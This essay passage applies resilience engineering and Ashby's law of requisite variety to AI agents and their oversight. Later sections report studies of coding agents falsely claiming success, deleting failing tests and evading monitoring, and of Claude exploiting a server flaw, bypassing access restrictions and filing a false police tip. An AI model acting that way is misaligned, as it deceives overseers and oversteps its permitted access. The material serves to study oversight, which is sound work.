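Copies of the same model are poor at helping one another when the work becomes harder. Suppose a software supplier changes the format of its invoices in a way that a particular model misreads. Every company that processes those invoices with the model has the same problem at the same time. A struggling copy can hand the task to another copy, but that copy came from the same training and probably has the same gap. A second attempt sometimes works, because companies give copies different instructions and tools and their output varies by chance. A colleague with different training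 would still be more likely to succeed. A network of identical agents is therefore more likely than a mixed team to end up in the last row of the table, and its managers may not notice the risk, because the copies cover for one another so well on ordinary days.

Sharing a provider has a similar effect. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) uses as its benchmark case the October 20, 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, which rents out the computers on which many other companies run their services. A breakdown at one layer disabled critical services for many seemingly unrelated organizations, and further outages, including at Microsoft's Azure and at Cloudflare, followed within about a month. For a company whose AI runs at such a provider, an outage amounts to a surge, because work keeps arriving while the capacity to do it disappears. A second provider is the obvious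 backup, but the first provider's other customers may have chosen the same one, and they will all turn to it within the same hour.

Backups can also be connected in ways nobody noticed. Woods summarizes a 2025 study in which Rayo and colleagues reanalyzed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. The automation's complexity sometimes hid connections that turned intended backups into, in effect, a single point of failure. And when one automated system compensated for another that was misbehaving, it could put the aircraft into an unusual state that made it even harder for the crew to recover.

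AI agents can also prolong a failure that they did not cause. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a minute and agents send it 900. A fault halves its capacity for three minutes, so 400 requests fail each minute. If the agents keep resending them, 1,200 are waiting when the fault ends. The service can then clear only 100 of these a minute, so it needs twelve more minutes to catch up. If the agents had noticed the failures and held back 300 of their less urgent requests each minute once the fault ended, the service would have caught up in three minutes. Woods similarly asks designers to make software agents adapt before they reach saturation, using capacity for maneuver as the guide.

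Applying lessons from cloud outages and cockpit automation to networks of AI agents is still an inference, but the arithmetic of lending spare capacity is the same for any kind of unit. A company needs to find out how often its AI systems fail for shared reasons, which it cannot learn by testing each system separately.

### A test on a failed train

Moerman and colleagues made what they call a first attempt to assess the theory against evidence by studying the Fyra V250, a high-speed train for the line between Amsterdam and Brussels. The Dutch and Belgian railways had little experience with building such trains, so they tried to pass on the risk by signing a fixed-price contract that left design and construction to a single supplier. The contract also took away most of their chance to monitor the work and step in early. The supplier delivered five years late. Passenger service began on December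 9, 2012, and the railways withdrew every V250 on January 17 after one train lost a base plate because of ice. They had already canceled the older train service on the route, so they had no backup.

The researchers used pattern matching. They wrote down what they expected based on the theory, looked for corresponding patterns in the record and judged whether the two agreed. The record included videos, internal memos, published and unpublished reports and the findings of a parliamentary inquiry. One researcher labeled 430 items in the record, and the team used the 176 that were relevant to its main proposition, that projects like this one can benefit from graceful extensibility.

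Of the 24 detailed statements, 21 matched. Seven of the ten proto-theorems matched in full, including all three about networks, for which there was plenty of material. The supplier did not share everything it knew about defects, the parties had no common fallback plan, and the Dutch government wanted competition among railways while it was the sole owner of the main one. The evidence for other proto-theorems was thin. Only 2% of the items, three or four, concerned the claim that no place in the network is best, and the inquiry material also pointed to the need for a "system integrator" and more supervision. The people who wanted an integrator presumably hoped it would see more than the others did, although a defender of the theory could call it just one more point of view.

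The three mismatches are more interesting than the matches because they involve the theory's central ideas. The researchers found nobody using capacity for maneuver to measure how much room was left, nobody treating risk as a function of it, and no evidence for the distinction between base and extended capacity. Moerman and colleagues explain that capacity for maneuver is a new concept that nobody can yet measure. This explanation is reasonable, but they also count two findings about its size as matches: early technical and organizational problems "exhausted" it, and effort rose while it shrank. Researchers can see that people are running out of options without having a number for it, but labeling without a measurement relies heavily on the labeler's judgment. One person did all the labeling, and Moerman and colleagues acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias. The Dutch railway reviewed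 the labels, but no second researcher checked them.

The researchers also chose the V250 because it had failed. A single failed case can show that the theory's vocabulary fits a long and messy record. It could also have counted against the theory, for example if one company had solved every problem alone. But Woods set out to explain why some systems keep adapting and others do not, and a study of failure alone cannot test that difference, as with Hollnagel's accident files. The researchers also did not compare the theory with rival explanations, such as a badly designed contract, which would account for many of the same facts. A better test would pair the V250 with a train that entered service smoothly and give both records, with the outcomes removed, to people who do not know which is which.

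### Could anything refute the theory?

Moerman and colleagues note that Woods himself called for empirical tests, which is odd because a theorem needs a proof. As a proof, the theory has a gap. Its two stated assumptions, finite resources and constant change, do not guarantee that events will exceed a unit's limits. The temperature in a room changes all day, and a heater of finite power can cope with it for years. Woods must also assume that change eventually outgrows any fixed range. That is plausible for hospitals and online services over long periods, but the theory relies heavily on it without listing it as an assumption.

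No evidence could disprove some of the theory's statements. Nobody will ever observe a hospital with infinite capacity, and if a company goes ten years without a serious surprise, a defender can reply that the surprise is still coming. Because the theory applies at every scale, the defender can also choose the unit of analysis afterwards. If a small restaurant with no visible reserve survives for forty years, the defender can argue that the real unit was the restaurant together with the owner's relatives, who worked for free in bad months. This may be true, but a theory is very hard to disprove if its units can always be redrawn.

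Other statements are easier to prove wrong. Woods expects units to overestimate their own capacity. A researcher could test this by asking fifty teams to predict the traffic at which their service will fail, then raising the traffic under controlled conditions. If half of the teams guessed too low, Woods would be wrong about the direction of the error. He also wants to predict what a proposed change will do. According to Surfing Complexity's *Plus c’est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021), he set six requirements for any theory of sustained adaptability, including that it offer a positive means for a unit to adjust how it adapts. His own theory offers one only in general terms. A manager can learn from it to keep a reserve and coordinate with neighbors, but not how large the reserve should be.

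The most useful claim to test is probably that base and extended capacity compete for resources. This cannot be true of every organization, because a clinic that drops pointless paperwork can treat more patients on ordinary days and still have more time in reserve. The trade-off must begin at some point after the waste is gone, and the theory is much weaker if its defenders can identify that point only after seeing the results.

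An idle nurse costs about as much as a busy one, but a company that rents AI by the task pays little for copies it is not using. It could therefore run with almost no slack on ordinary days and still expand when demand rises, which Woods's trade-off seems to rule out. This would probably work when volume rises at one company. For a problem that no copy can solve, or an outage that hits every customer, the company would need a different model or people who still know the work. It has to pay to keep those people in practice even when it does not need them.

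## How much variety must a controller have?

A company that starts a hundred more copies of an AI model can do more work, but it may not gain any new ways of responding. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), set out his law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Requisite variety is the range of responses a controller needs to cope with the disturbances it faces.

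### Ashby's law

Ashby imagined a game between two players. The first picks a disturbance. The second sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome of each combination. The second player wants the outcomes to vary as little as possible. Ashby assumed that, for any fixed response, different disturbances give different outcomes. It follows that:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

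Suppose a delivery can run anywhere from 0 to 11 hours late, in whole hours, and a dispatcher can make up 0, 1, 2 or 3 of those hours. With these 12 disturbances and 4 responses, at least 3 outcomes remain, because each response can turn only one delay into any particular arrival time, so four responses can bring at most four delays to the same arrival time. The dispatcher can reach this minimum by making every delivery 0, 4 or 8 hours late. If the dispatcher can make up only 0 hours or 1, at least 6 outcomes remain.

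Ashby also proved a version that takes account of how often things happen:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For N equally likely possibilities, it is the base-2 logarithm of N. H(D) is the uncertainty about which disturbance will occur, H(R) the uncertainty about the response and H(E) the uncertainty about the outcome. H(E) is at least H(D) minus H(R) if the disturbance fully determines the response and if, once the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. With 12 equally likely delays and 4 responses used equally often, H(D) is about 3.58 bits and H(R) is 2 bits, so H(E) is at least 1.58 bits, the same as for 3 equally likely outcomes. With 2 responses used equally often, H(E) is at least 2.58 bits, the same as for 6 equally likely outcomes.

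The entropy version can make rare events look unimportant. If 89% of deliveries are on time and each of the other eleven delays happens 1% of the time, H(D) falls to about 0.9 bits. But all twelve delays are still possible, and under the counting version four responses still leave at least three outcomes. The count is often more useful for an organization worried about surprises.

### What the law leaves out

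Enough variety is necessary for control but not sufficient. The law limits how uniform the outcomes can be, and uniform outcomes are not always good. A dispatcher who always makes up as much time as possible leaves nine outcomes, from 0 to 8 hours late, with an average of 3 hours if all delays are equally likely. The dispatcher who keeps to three outcomes averages 4 hours late, because they sometimes make up less time than they could to keep the results more uniform.

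The responses also have to be the right ones. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests but does not know which. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. If the butler recognizes the guest, he can please any of them, with gin for Mrs. B and sherry for either man. The whisky adds variety, but none of the guests drink it, so stocking more kinds of whisky would not help.

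Sherry suits both men, so two drinks are enough for three guests and Ashby's condition does not hold. Ashby extended the law to cover such cases. If a single response can bring up to *k* disturbances to the same outcome, the minimum number of outcomes is *k* times smaller. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects the stronger claim, often quoted as the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Its example is a bacterium that copes with a complex environment by only speeding up or slowing down its random movements. An organization can also arrange for differences between disturbances not to matter. A hospital with a backup generator can respond to a power cut in the same way whether a storm or a careless builder caused it.

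### Must a good controller contain a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970) went further in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, arguing that the simplest optimal regulator (their word for a controller) is a fixed rule that assigns one response to each state of the system. They call such a rule a model. A regulator is optimal in their sense if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. If it sometimes responded to the same state in two ways that led to different outcomes, it could make the outcomes more uniform by favoring one response, so it would not be optimal. Any responses an optimal regulator alternates between must therefore lead to the same outcome, so the simplest optimal regulator uses only one of them.

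Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem proves much less than its title suggests. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator could count as a model just by copying the system's state, and that the proof assumes the regulator knows this state perfectly. A wall chart that pairs each alarm with the best button to press would also count as a model. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, although they considered these needlessly complex. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in practice.

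Wentworth repaired the theorem by adding conditions. A controller must keep a real model, meaning probabilities for the states the system might be in, if:

- it has to make the best possible decisions,
- some of its information arrives early and has to be stored,
- it has to store as little as possible,
- later information can confront it with many different problems.

An on-call engineer is in roughly this position, learning about a service all week without knowing what will break on Saturday. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, though the beliefs may be trivial. The original theorem is therefore a poor argument that overseers must understand their AI agents, but Wentworth's version is a better one, at least for overseers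 who face unfamiliar problems.

### Beer's two remedies

The British management theorist Stafford Beer applied Ashby's law to organizations. According to *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014), he emphasized that organizations need enough variety to be viable. Because managers always face more variety than they can attend to, Beer suggested that they reduce the variety that reaches them, which he called attenuation, or increase their own, which he called amplification.

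Attenuation works well when it removes the disturbances themselves. If the delivery company drops the routes that cause the eight longest delays, only four delays remain, and the dispatcher's four responses can bring them all to the same outcome. Suppose the company instead keeps the routes and simplifies the dispatcher's job with a screen that shows each delay only as green, yellow or red. The dispatcher can't tell delays of the same color apart, so they can give at most three different responses, and the minimum rises from three outcomes to four. Ashby drew a similar distinction in biology. An organism should block disturbances that threaten it, but take in as much information as it can use against them.

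The dispatcher could amplify their own variety by hiring another courier firm or letting drivers decide how to make up lost time. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) also use a delivery company as an example, and argue that there is often a trade-off between variety and alignment. Drivers with more freedom can handle more disturbances, but they can also act against the company's goals, and rules that prevent this leave them with fewer ways to respond.

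### What AI adds and what it takes away

AI can amplify a controller's variety cheaply. A dispatcher with an AI agent can compare hundreds of routes and write to customers in languages nobody at the company speaks. An agent that responds to outages might let a small night shift make repairs it could not make alone. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, argues from Ashby's law that an agent's capability depends on how many of the possible situations it covers, as well as on computing power. By this standard, a model that becomes twice as fast but still fails on the same cases is not a better controller.

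Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will actually do. Ashby's law concerns effective variety. An agent that knows forty ways to repair a database but has permission to use only three has at most three responses.

The same distinction helps explain how a company can lose variety by adopting a very capable model. Suppose an insurer has ten claims handlers, each with their own way of dealing with a strange claim, and replaces them all with one model. The model could probably use any of the ten methods if asked, but under a single set of instructions it may use only two, so the insurer would have less effective variety despite having more intrinsic variety.

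Not every difference between people is worth keeping. Ashby's full inequality has an extra term:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H<sub>D</sub>(R) − H(R)

H<sub>D</sub>(R) is the uncertainty that remains about the response when the disturbance is known. If two handlers treat identical claims differently for no good reason, their disagreement adds to both H<sub>D</sub>(R) and H(R) and does not lower the minimum. A consistent model could replace them without loss of control. But the insurer does lose control if the handlers were responding to real differences between claims that the model does not detect. It should therefore find out why its handlers disagree before it replaces them.

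### Can overseers keep up with AI agents?

AI agents' own behavior is a source of disturbances for the people who oversee them. In another of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions whose maneuvers amount to ten million bits a day. The general's signallers can send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of what complete control would require. A cleverer general would have the same problem, because a regulator cannot control more variety than its channels can carry.

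Several papers describe human overseers in much the same position. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents can act at superhuman speed and scale, and that shutting them down or reversing their actions may not work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that the volume and complexity of agents' output can overload reviewers. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a one-time audit cannot be enough by itself because a fleet of agents keeps producing new behavior, though it says this is an application of Ashby's law and not a proof. *The CASE Framework* (2026) reports a remedy from practitioners that resembles Beer's: machines absorb the variety while people set boundaries and answer for the consequences.

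These arguments are plausible, but they can make the task look harder than it is. Overseers need separate responses only for differences that matter. If the only concern is whether an agent's email goes to the right person, the overseer has two cases to tell apart, however many ways the agent could word the email. The arguments are much stronger for an agent that writes software, because there may be too many harmful variations to list. Giving the job to a monitoring program helps with volume, but someone then has to check the program.

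*Special Operations Forces* (2016), a paper on military organization, argues that requisite variety is not enough when disturbances come at several scales. An overseer who can correct any single agent may still be unable to stop a thousand agents that all make the same small mistake at once.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested Ashby's requirements on AI judges, which are models that check the output of other models. In one experiment, two language models followed instructions with constraints that a program could verify, such as a length limit. A judge criticized each response, and the model that wrote it then revised it.

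| Feedback before the revision | Constraints met afterwards |
|---|---|
| Judge saw only the response | 70% |
| No feedback, only a request to revise | 87% |
| Judge also saw the instructions | 88% |
| Exact list of the failures | 90% |

The models had met 84% of the constraints before revising, so the judge that saw only the response made things worse. Seeing none of the task is an unusually severe handicap, but in a smaller follow-up, a judge that saw the user's request without the constraints did nearly as much damage. A company could easily create this second situation by asking a reviewer to check an agent's work without showing them the policy the agent was supposed to follow.

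On a subset of the responses, showing the judge about 63% of the constraints raised the pass rate by 4.2 percentage points, almost as much as the 4.8 points gained by showing it all of them. More detailed reports were not reliably better. Among the reports that listed defects, the exact list of failures was the least varied and helped most, because it was accurate. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the capacity of the reporting channel is "necessary but far from sufficient". They had written down their predictions in advance, but only 32 of the 81 they tested met the bar they had set, and most of the theory's quantitative predictions failed. The study is good evidence for showing overseers the requirements, but it gives little reason to trust Ashby's law to predict how much a particular kind of oversight will help.

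### Can anyone count variety?

Ashby could count disturbances because he had drawn up the tables himself. In a real organization, someone first has to decide which disturbances count as different. An emergency department faces five kinds of patient if its staff count triage levels and thousands if they count diagnoses. Ashby acknowledged that every real system has an indefinitely large number of possible inputs and that the observer has to choose among them. Chin and colleagues add that norms, beliefs and knowledge change, so a social system that has enough variety now may not have enough later.

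This lets people reach any conclusion they like. A critic of AI oversight can divide the agents' behavior into a million kinds and conclude that the overseers can't cope, while a vendor can sort the same behavior into "safe", "unsafe" and "unclear" and conclude that they can. Neither way of counting shows whether the overseers can cope.

Even so, a rough count can sometimes prove that an organization has too little variety. Suppose a hospital lists 12 emergencies and has 4 responses, no two emergencies have the same outcome under the same response, and only 2 of the possible outcomes are acceptable. The 12 emergencies will then produce at least 3 different outcomes, so at least one will be unacceptable. Emergencies missing from the list cannot change this conclusion. But such a list can never prove that the hospital has enough variety, because the next emergency may be one nobody thought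 of.

Proving that a controller has too few responses requires a complete list of them. A company can list what its software has permission to do, but listing what its people might do is much harder. An inventory of Mackay Memorial's responses on the morning before the explosion in New Taipei City would probably not have included rinsing burns in the shower rooms. Ashby's law applies to the responses a controller has at the time, and the staff coped partly by adding to theirs.

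## How does real work differ from the work written into AI systems?

Disaster plans miss things like the shower rooms at Mackay Memorial because their writers work from an idea of how the job is done. Resilience engineers call this idea *work-as-imagined*, meaning work as designers, managers and procedure writers believe people do it. *Work-as-done* is what people actually do, including their adjustments and workarounds. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) traces the distinction to French ergonomists of the 1950s.

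The difference matters more when a company gives work to an AI agent. A new employee with a poor manual can ask the person at the next desk. An agent starts with what the company has written down or recorded and what its model learned in training, which may not include what that person knows.

### Four versions of the same job

Hollnagel argues that nobody can fully prescribe work, because every procedure assumes conditions such as enough staff and working equipment. A chip factory can come close to meeting its assumed conditions, because even small deviations there are expensive enough to justify strict control, but an airport or a hospital can't.

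It also matters whose work a person is imagining. Someone who plans their own morning finds out by noon what they got wrong, but a person who writes a procedure for others works elsewhere, often from old information, and may never hear how it turned out.

Steven Shorrock, a safety specialist at EUROCONTROL, made the division finer. Shorrock (2019), in *Procedures and the Varieties of Human Work*, separates the written rules from the beliefs behind them. Shorrock (2020), in *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*, deals with what people say about their work. Together these give four varieties:

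- *Work-as-imagined* is what people believe about a job, usually somebody else's.
- *Work-as-prescribed* is the job according to rules, checklists and job descriptions.
- *Work-as-disclosed* is what people say or write about the job.
- *Work-as-done* is the job itself.

People's accounts of work differ from the work itself because people don't know all of it, can't easily explain the technical parts, or fear the consequences of being honest. *Reflection on the varieties of human work*, by a patient safety manager in Britain's National Health Service, warns inspectors that even a visit to the ward gives a limited picture. Staff behave differently when watched, and they tell visitors what makes the staff look best.

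### Why nurses work around barcodes

Many hospitals require nurses to scan the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine before giving a dose. A computer checks both against the doctor's order. In *Workarounds to barcode medication administration systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and Telles (2008) studied how staff actually used these systems. They watched the work, interviewed people, took part in a hospital's own hazard analysis and reviewed the log of scans that staff had overridden.

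Koppel and colleagues identified 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*. Some nurses didn't scan the patient's wristband, some didn't scan the medicine, and some ignored the alerts. They usually had a reason, such as a medicine or patient with no barcode, a package with several, or a label that covered the code. A nurse giving an intravenous drug might have to wake the patient to reach the wristband. Most of the workarounds came from poor design of this kind, and the researchers advised hospitals to make the protocol easier to follow than to work around.

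Following the rule every time would have taken hours. Suppose a nurse gives 50 doses in a shift, one in ten will not scan, and each new label takes 15 minutes to arrive. The nurse loses 75 minutes waiting. A ward with eight nurses loses ten hours, more than one extra nurse could make up in an eight-hour shift. Unions have long known that obeying every rule can stop an organization. In 1968 a new union of American air traffic controllers told its members to keep strictly to the official distances between aircraft, which caused long delays.

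A workaround can be unsafe even when there is a good reason for it. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes the first nurse its writer watched using a new barcode system. The label on the medicine was smudged, so the nurse copied the label from the hospital's ordering system. The computer was therefore comparing the order with a copy of itself, and it would have approved the dose even if the nurse had been holding the wrong drug. The same newsletter cites a 2021 study by Mulac and colleagues, which found that barcode problems were still rampant 13 years after Koppel's study.

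Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, in *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, want to compare imagined work with actual work without insisting that one is right and the other wrong. This is a sensible way to begin a study, because investigators tend to assume that the manual is right. But the hospital eventually has to judge, and in this case its designers were wrong to expect readable labels and the nurse was wrong to get around the check.

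### The law of fluency

When nurses work around every missing barcode, medicines arrive on time and managers see a system that works. This is an example of Woods's *law of fluency*, which holds that skill makes hard work look easy. In *The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*, Woods adds that such adaptations keep a system functioning but can make it more brittle later if nobody manages them.

Suppose a clerk processes 1,000 supplier invoices a month, and 120 of them have something wrong. She settles 110 herself, with a phone call or from memory, and passes 10 to her supervisor. The supervisor believes that 1% of invoices cause trouble, when the true figure is 12%. If each problem takes the supervisor ten minutes, they spend under two hours a month on them. If the clerk were replaced by someone who followed the manual to the letter, all 120 would go to the supervisor, who would spend 20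 hours a month on them.

The law is hard to test in this form because a job that looks easy may actually be easy. One way to check is to give the job to a competent newcomer who has only the manual. A company that gives the invoices to an AI agent is running roughly this experiment, even if it doesn't intend to.

### From procedure to prompt

The clerk's company might begin with its manual, which tells her to match each invoice to an order, pay within 30 days and send mismatches to the supervisor. A developer then interviews her. She explains that small freight charges are fine except from one supplier that tends to bill them twice. After years of phoning any supplier whose bank details change, she does it without thinking and forgets to mention it. She also keeps quiet about paying one struggling supplier early, because she isn't sure she is allowed to.

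The developer turns the manual and the interview notes into a prompt, the written instructions an agent receives before it starts. The developer rewrites the remark about freight as "accept freight charges under $50" and leaves out the exception because it would have made the rule untidy.

| What the clerk does | What reaches the agent | Who notices the gap first |
|---|---|---|
| Matches invoices to orders | The whole rule | There is no gap |
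| Accepts freight charges, except from one supplier | The rule without the exception | Perhaps an auditor, a year later |
| Phones when bank details change | Nothing | The real supplier, when its money doesn't arrive |
| Pays a struggling supplier early | Nothing | The factory, when deliveries stop |

The clerk would have noticed all three gaps, but she may have another job by now. The developer, like Hollnagel's procedure writer, is imagining someone else's work from a distance. The monthly report doesn't help much, because it probably measures how well the agent follows the rules in the prompt.

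A capable model will fill some gaps from general knowledge, including many of the tacit checks that every clerk makes. Fraud through changed bank details is well known, so a good agent would probably be suspicious of a change without being told. General knowledge is a poor substitute for what only one clerk knows, though. The agent has no way to guess that a particular supplier will go out of business if it has to wait 30 days for payment.

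A playbook, which lists the steps for a particular situation such as an outage, has the same weakness. The problem is worse here because the writers are imagining events that seldom happen, so they get few chances to correct the playbook.

Shorrock recommends designing procedures from work-as-done. Designers should first understand the real work, then draft the rules with the people who do it, try the draft in practice, compare it with the real work, and repeat until the difference is acceptable. They should keep monitoring the difference afterwards. For the invoices, this could mean running the agent beside the clerk for a few months without letting it pay anyone. Whenever the two disagree, either one of them has made a mistake or the clerk knows something that isn't in the prompt. This means doing the work twice for a while, and it has to happen before the clerk leaves.

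### Can a model learn the real job from records?

One objection is that the company could train a model on five years of the clerk's invoices, emails and payments instead of relying on its manual. Because those records come from the work itself rather than from someone's idea of it, the model might learn work-as-done better than any procedure writer could describe it.

The objection is partly right. The payment records contain every freight charge the clerk accepted and every one she refused, so a model could recover the exception the developer dropped. It could also find habits she would never have mentioned in an interview because she was embarrassed by them or didn't know she had them.

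But records can omit the checks people make and the problems they catch, so a model trained on them can learn the wrong lesson. Suppose 40 messages a year announce new bank details. The clerk phones to check each one, finds that two are fraudulent and deletes those. The records now show 38 changes, all followed by payment. A model trained on them would learn that new bank details are always genuine, when the records contain no frauds only because the clerk's calls caught them. The training could even make the model less likely to question new bank details than it was before.

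In the barcode studies, too, a log of overrides would probably have missed the nurse with the smudged label, because a copied label scans like any other, so someone had to be there to see it. Koppel and colleagues used the override log but combined it with observation and interviews. AI tools that write medical notes from a recorded consultation have a similar limit. They can record what the doctor said much more fully than the doctor's own notes would, but they miss what the doctor noticed without saying aloud, such as how the patient walked.

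Records also go out of date. Hollnagel calls work-as-done a moving target because conditions, demands and resources keep changing. Trierveiler, Woltjer and Sell (2025), in *AI/ML for exploring future variability scenarios in complex sociotechnical systems*, propose using machine learning to track these changes. Forecasting models and programs that flag unusual behavior could, they suggest, detect early signs that work is changing, at a scale no expert could match. They have reviewed the literature but not yet applied the models to a workplace, and they list data quality among their main concerns.

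A company could compare the two approaches by giving the same hard cases to an agent built from the manual and to one trained on records. The testers would have to collect these cases by watching the clerk or asking her to recall them. If they took the cases from the records, the test would omit the same things the training omitted, and the agent trained on records would look better than it is.

### What agents do and what they report

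Shorrock's four varieties of work also apply to agents. Developers imagine what an agent will do, the prompt prescribes it, and the log of its actions shows what it did. The agent discloses its work in a summary, which is mostly what a busy manager reads.

Zhang and a team at Transluce, an AI oversight lab, compared the last two in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). They examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. In about 2% of them the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it evaded monitoring. In one session, an agent asked to update a set of tests deleted one that it could not get to work, noted the deletion in its reasoning and then reported that it had converted the tests. Other agents claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their changes when it had not.

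Two percent of the 8,600 sessions is about 170. That rate is low enough for a manager to get used to trusting the summaries, but a company that runs 500 sessions a day would get ten seriously misleading reports daily. Human programmers also exaggerate, but Zhang's study gives no comparable figure for them.

### Agents that work around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes four categories of actions that its Claude models took on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

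Most of the cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. In one case, a model could not reach a scientific tool hosted by a university, so it found a way into the university's server.

The best-known case was different because nothing blocked the model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. On July 18, the model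 submitted the form, writing that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. The police site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it on September 28.

Anthropic wrote that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Shorrock has a category for work like this, which follows the prescription but is not what others imagined. The people who wrote the list had presumably thought of ways a model could do damage on a website, but not of a false statement to the police. They could ban forms, but that would also stop the model from using a search box. Shorrock warns that tighter procedures can take away freedom that the work requires.

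Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior. It is also changing how it trains its models. When Anthropic tried its new monitoring tools, they blocked every case in the report, but they may still miss new kinds of cases. Disconnecting the models is safer than relying on monitoring and has few drawbacks in a test, but a customer whose agent books flights can't do it because the agent needs internet access.

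The report does not establish how common any of this is. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that it doesn't give the number of incidents or of transcripts Anthropic reviewed. The report also collects only bad outcomes, which is the bias Hollnagel finds in accident files. In the same period, Claude may have worked around thousands of broken links and missing files in ways that satisfied everyone involved.

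### Is this what nurses do?

This does resemble the barcode workarounds. In both cases, somebody wanted a task finished, the usual way was blocked, and another way was open. Resilience engineers admire this persistence in people, such as the young physician in Taiwan who ordered burn ointment without waiting for the disaster plan.

However, the nurses were working around their own employer's process, in a ward they knew, for patients in front of them, while Claude went around restrictions set by outsiders. The fee a state agency charges for its data is the agency's decision, not a defect in the design of Claude's task. The lesson from the workaround is also different, because Koppel's 31 causes gave hospitals a list of things to repair, while a model that avoids a fee mostly needs repair itself.

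Nurses and AI models also work under different pressures. A nurse who stops at a smudged label leaves a patient without medicine, whereas if Claude had stopped and reported that it could not reach the university's tool, a test would have ended early. Training that rewards finished tasks may push a model to work around obstacles much as a full ward pushes a nurse, but the developer controls the training, while a hospital can't control how many people fall ill. Workarounds also spread slowly from nurse to nurse, while every copy of a model has the same tendencies from its first day. Normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard, is a danger with both, but it may not be gradual with a model.

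Many of these cases happened in tests, so it is uncertain how well they predict ordinary use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six of the company's models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Claude might therefore behave better at work than Anthropic's report suggests, although results for OpenAI's models may not hold for Anthropic's.

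Hsu and Arnesen also tried to find out why. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its success rate, but explaining the test's purpose had a large effect, with the right and wrong explanations moving the rate in opposite directions. The false police tip may have a similar cause. Anthropic thinks that Claude was only producing example content for its task, and none of its written rules mentioned that real people would read the form.

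## What happens to thoroughness when AI speeds up routine work?

A nurse who skips a barcode scan gives up a check to save time. Hollnagel believes that everyone makes choices like this at work, and in a 2009 book he called this the *efficiency-thoroughness trade-off*, or ETTO. Thoroughness is the time and effort people put into preparing: recognizing the situation, choosing a plan and confirming that conditions are right for it. Efficiency means keeping preparation short to leave more time for the work itself. In slides that share the book's title, *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel (2013) argues that nobody can maximize both, because both use the same limited time. An activity needs a minimum of each to succeed, since people may run out of time to act if they prepare for too long and may do the wrong thing if they act too soon.

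AI speeds up producing work more than checking it. A model can draft fifty code changes or fifty hypotheses in an afternoon, but someone still has to find out whether they are any good. If checking doesn't speed up too, people have to let the work pile up or check it less carefully.

### Everyday shortcuts

Air traffic controllers at Frankfurt shorten the standard phrases they use with pilots. In Hollnagel's example, one instruction takes about 4.7 seconds in full and 3.0 seconds in the short form. At peak times the controllers handle about 50 arrivals an hour and speak to each about 14 times, which makes 700 transmissions. At 4.7 seconds each, these would fill 55 minutes of every hour, not counting the time pilots take to repeat instructions back, so the controllers could hardly handle this much traffic using the full phrases. The short form reduces the total to 35 minutes.

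People rarely calculate such savings and instead rely on rules of thumb. Patient Safety Solutions' *ETTO's* (2009), a review of the book, lists many of these rules, such as "It looks fine", "It normally works" and "There's no time to do it now". Two of the rules are risky together. If a programmer assumes a reviewer will check the code later, and the reviewer assumes the programmer has already tested it, nobody checks it.

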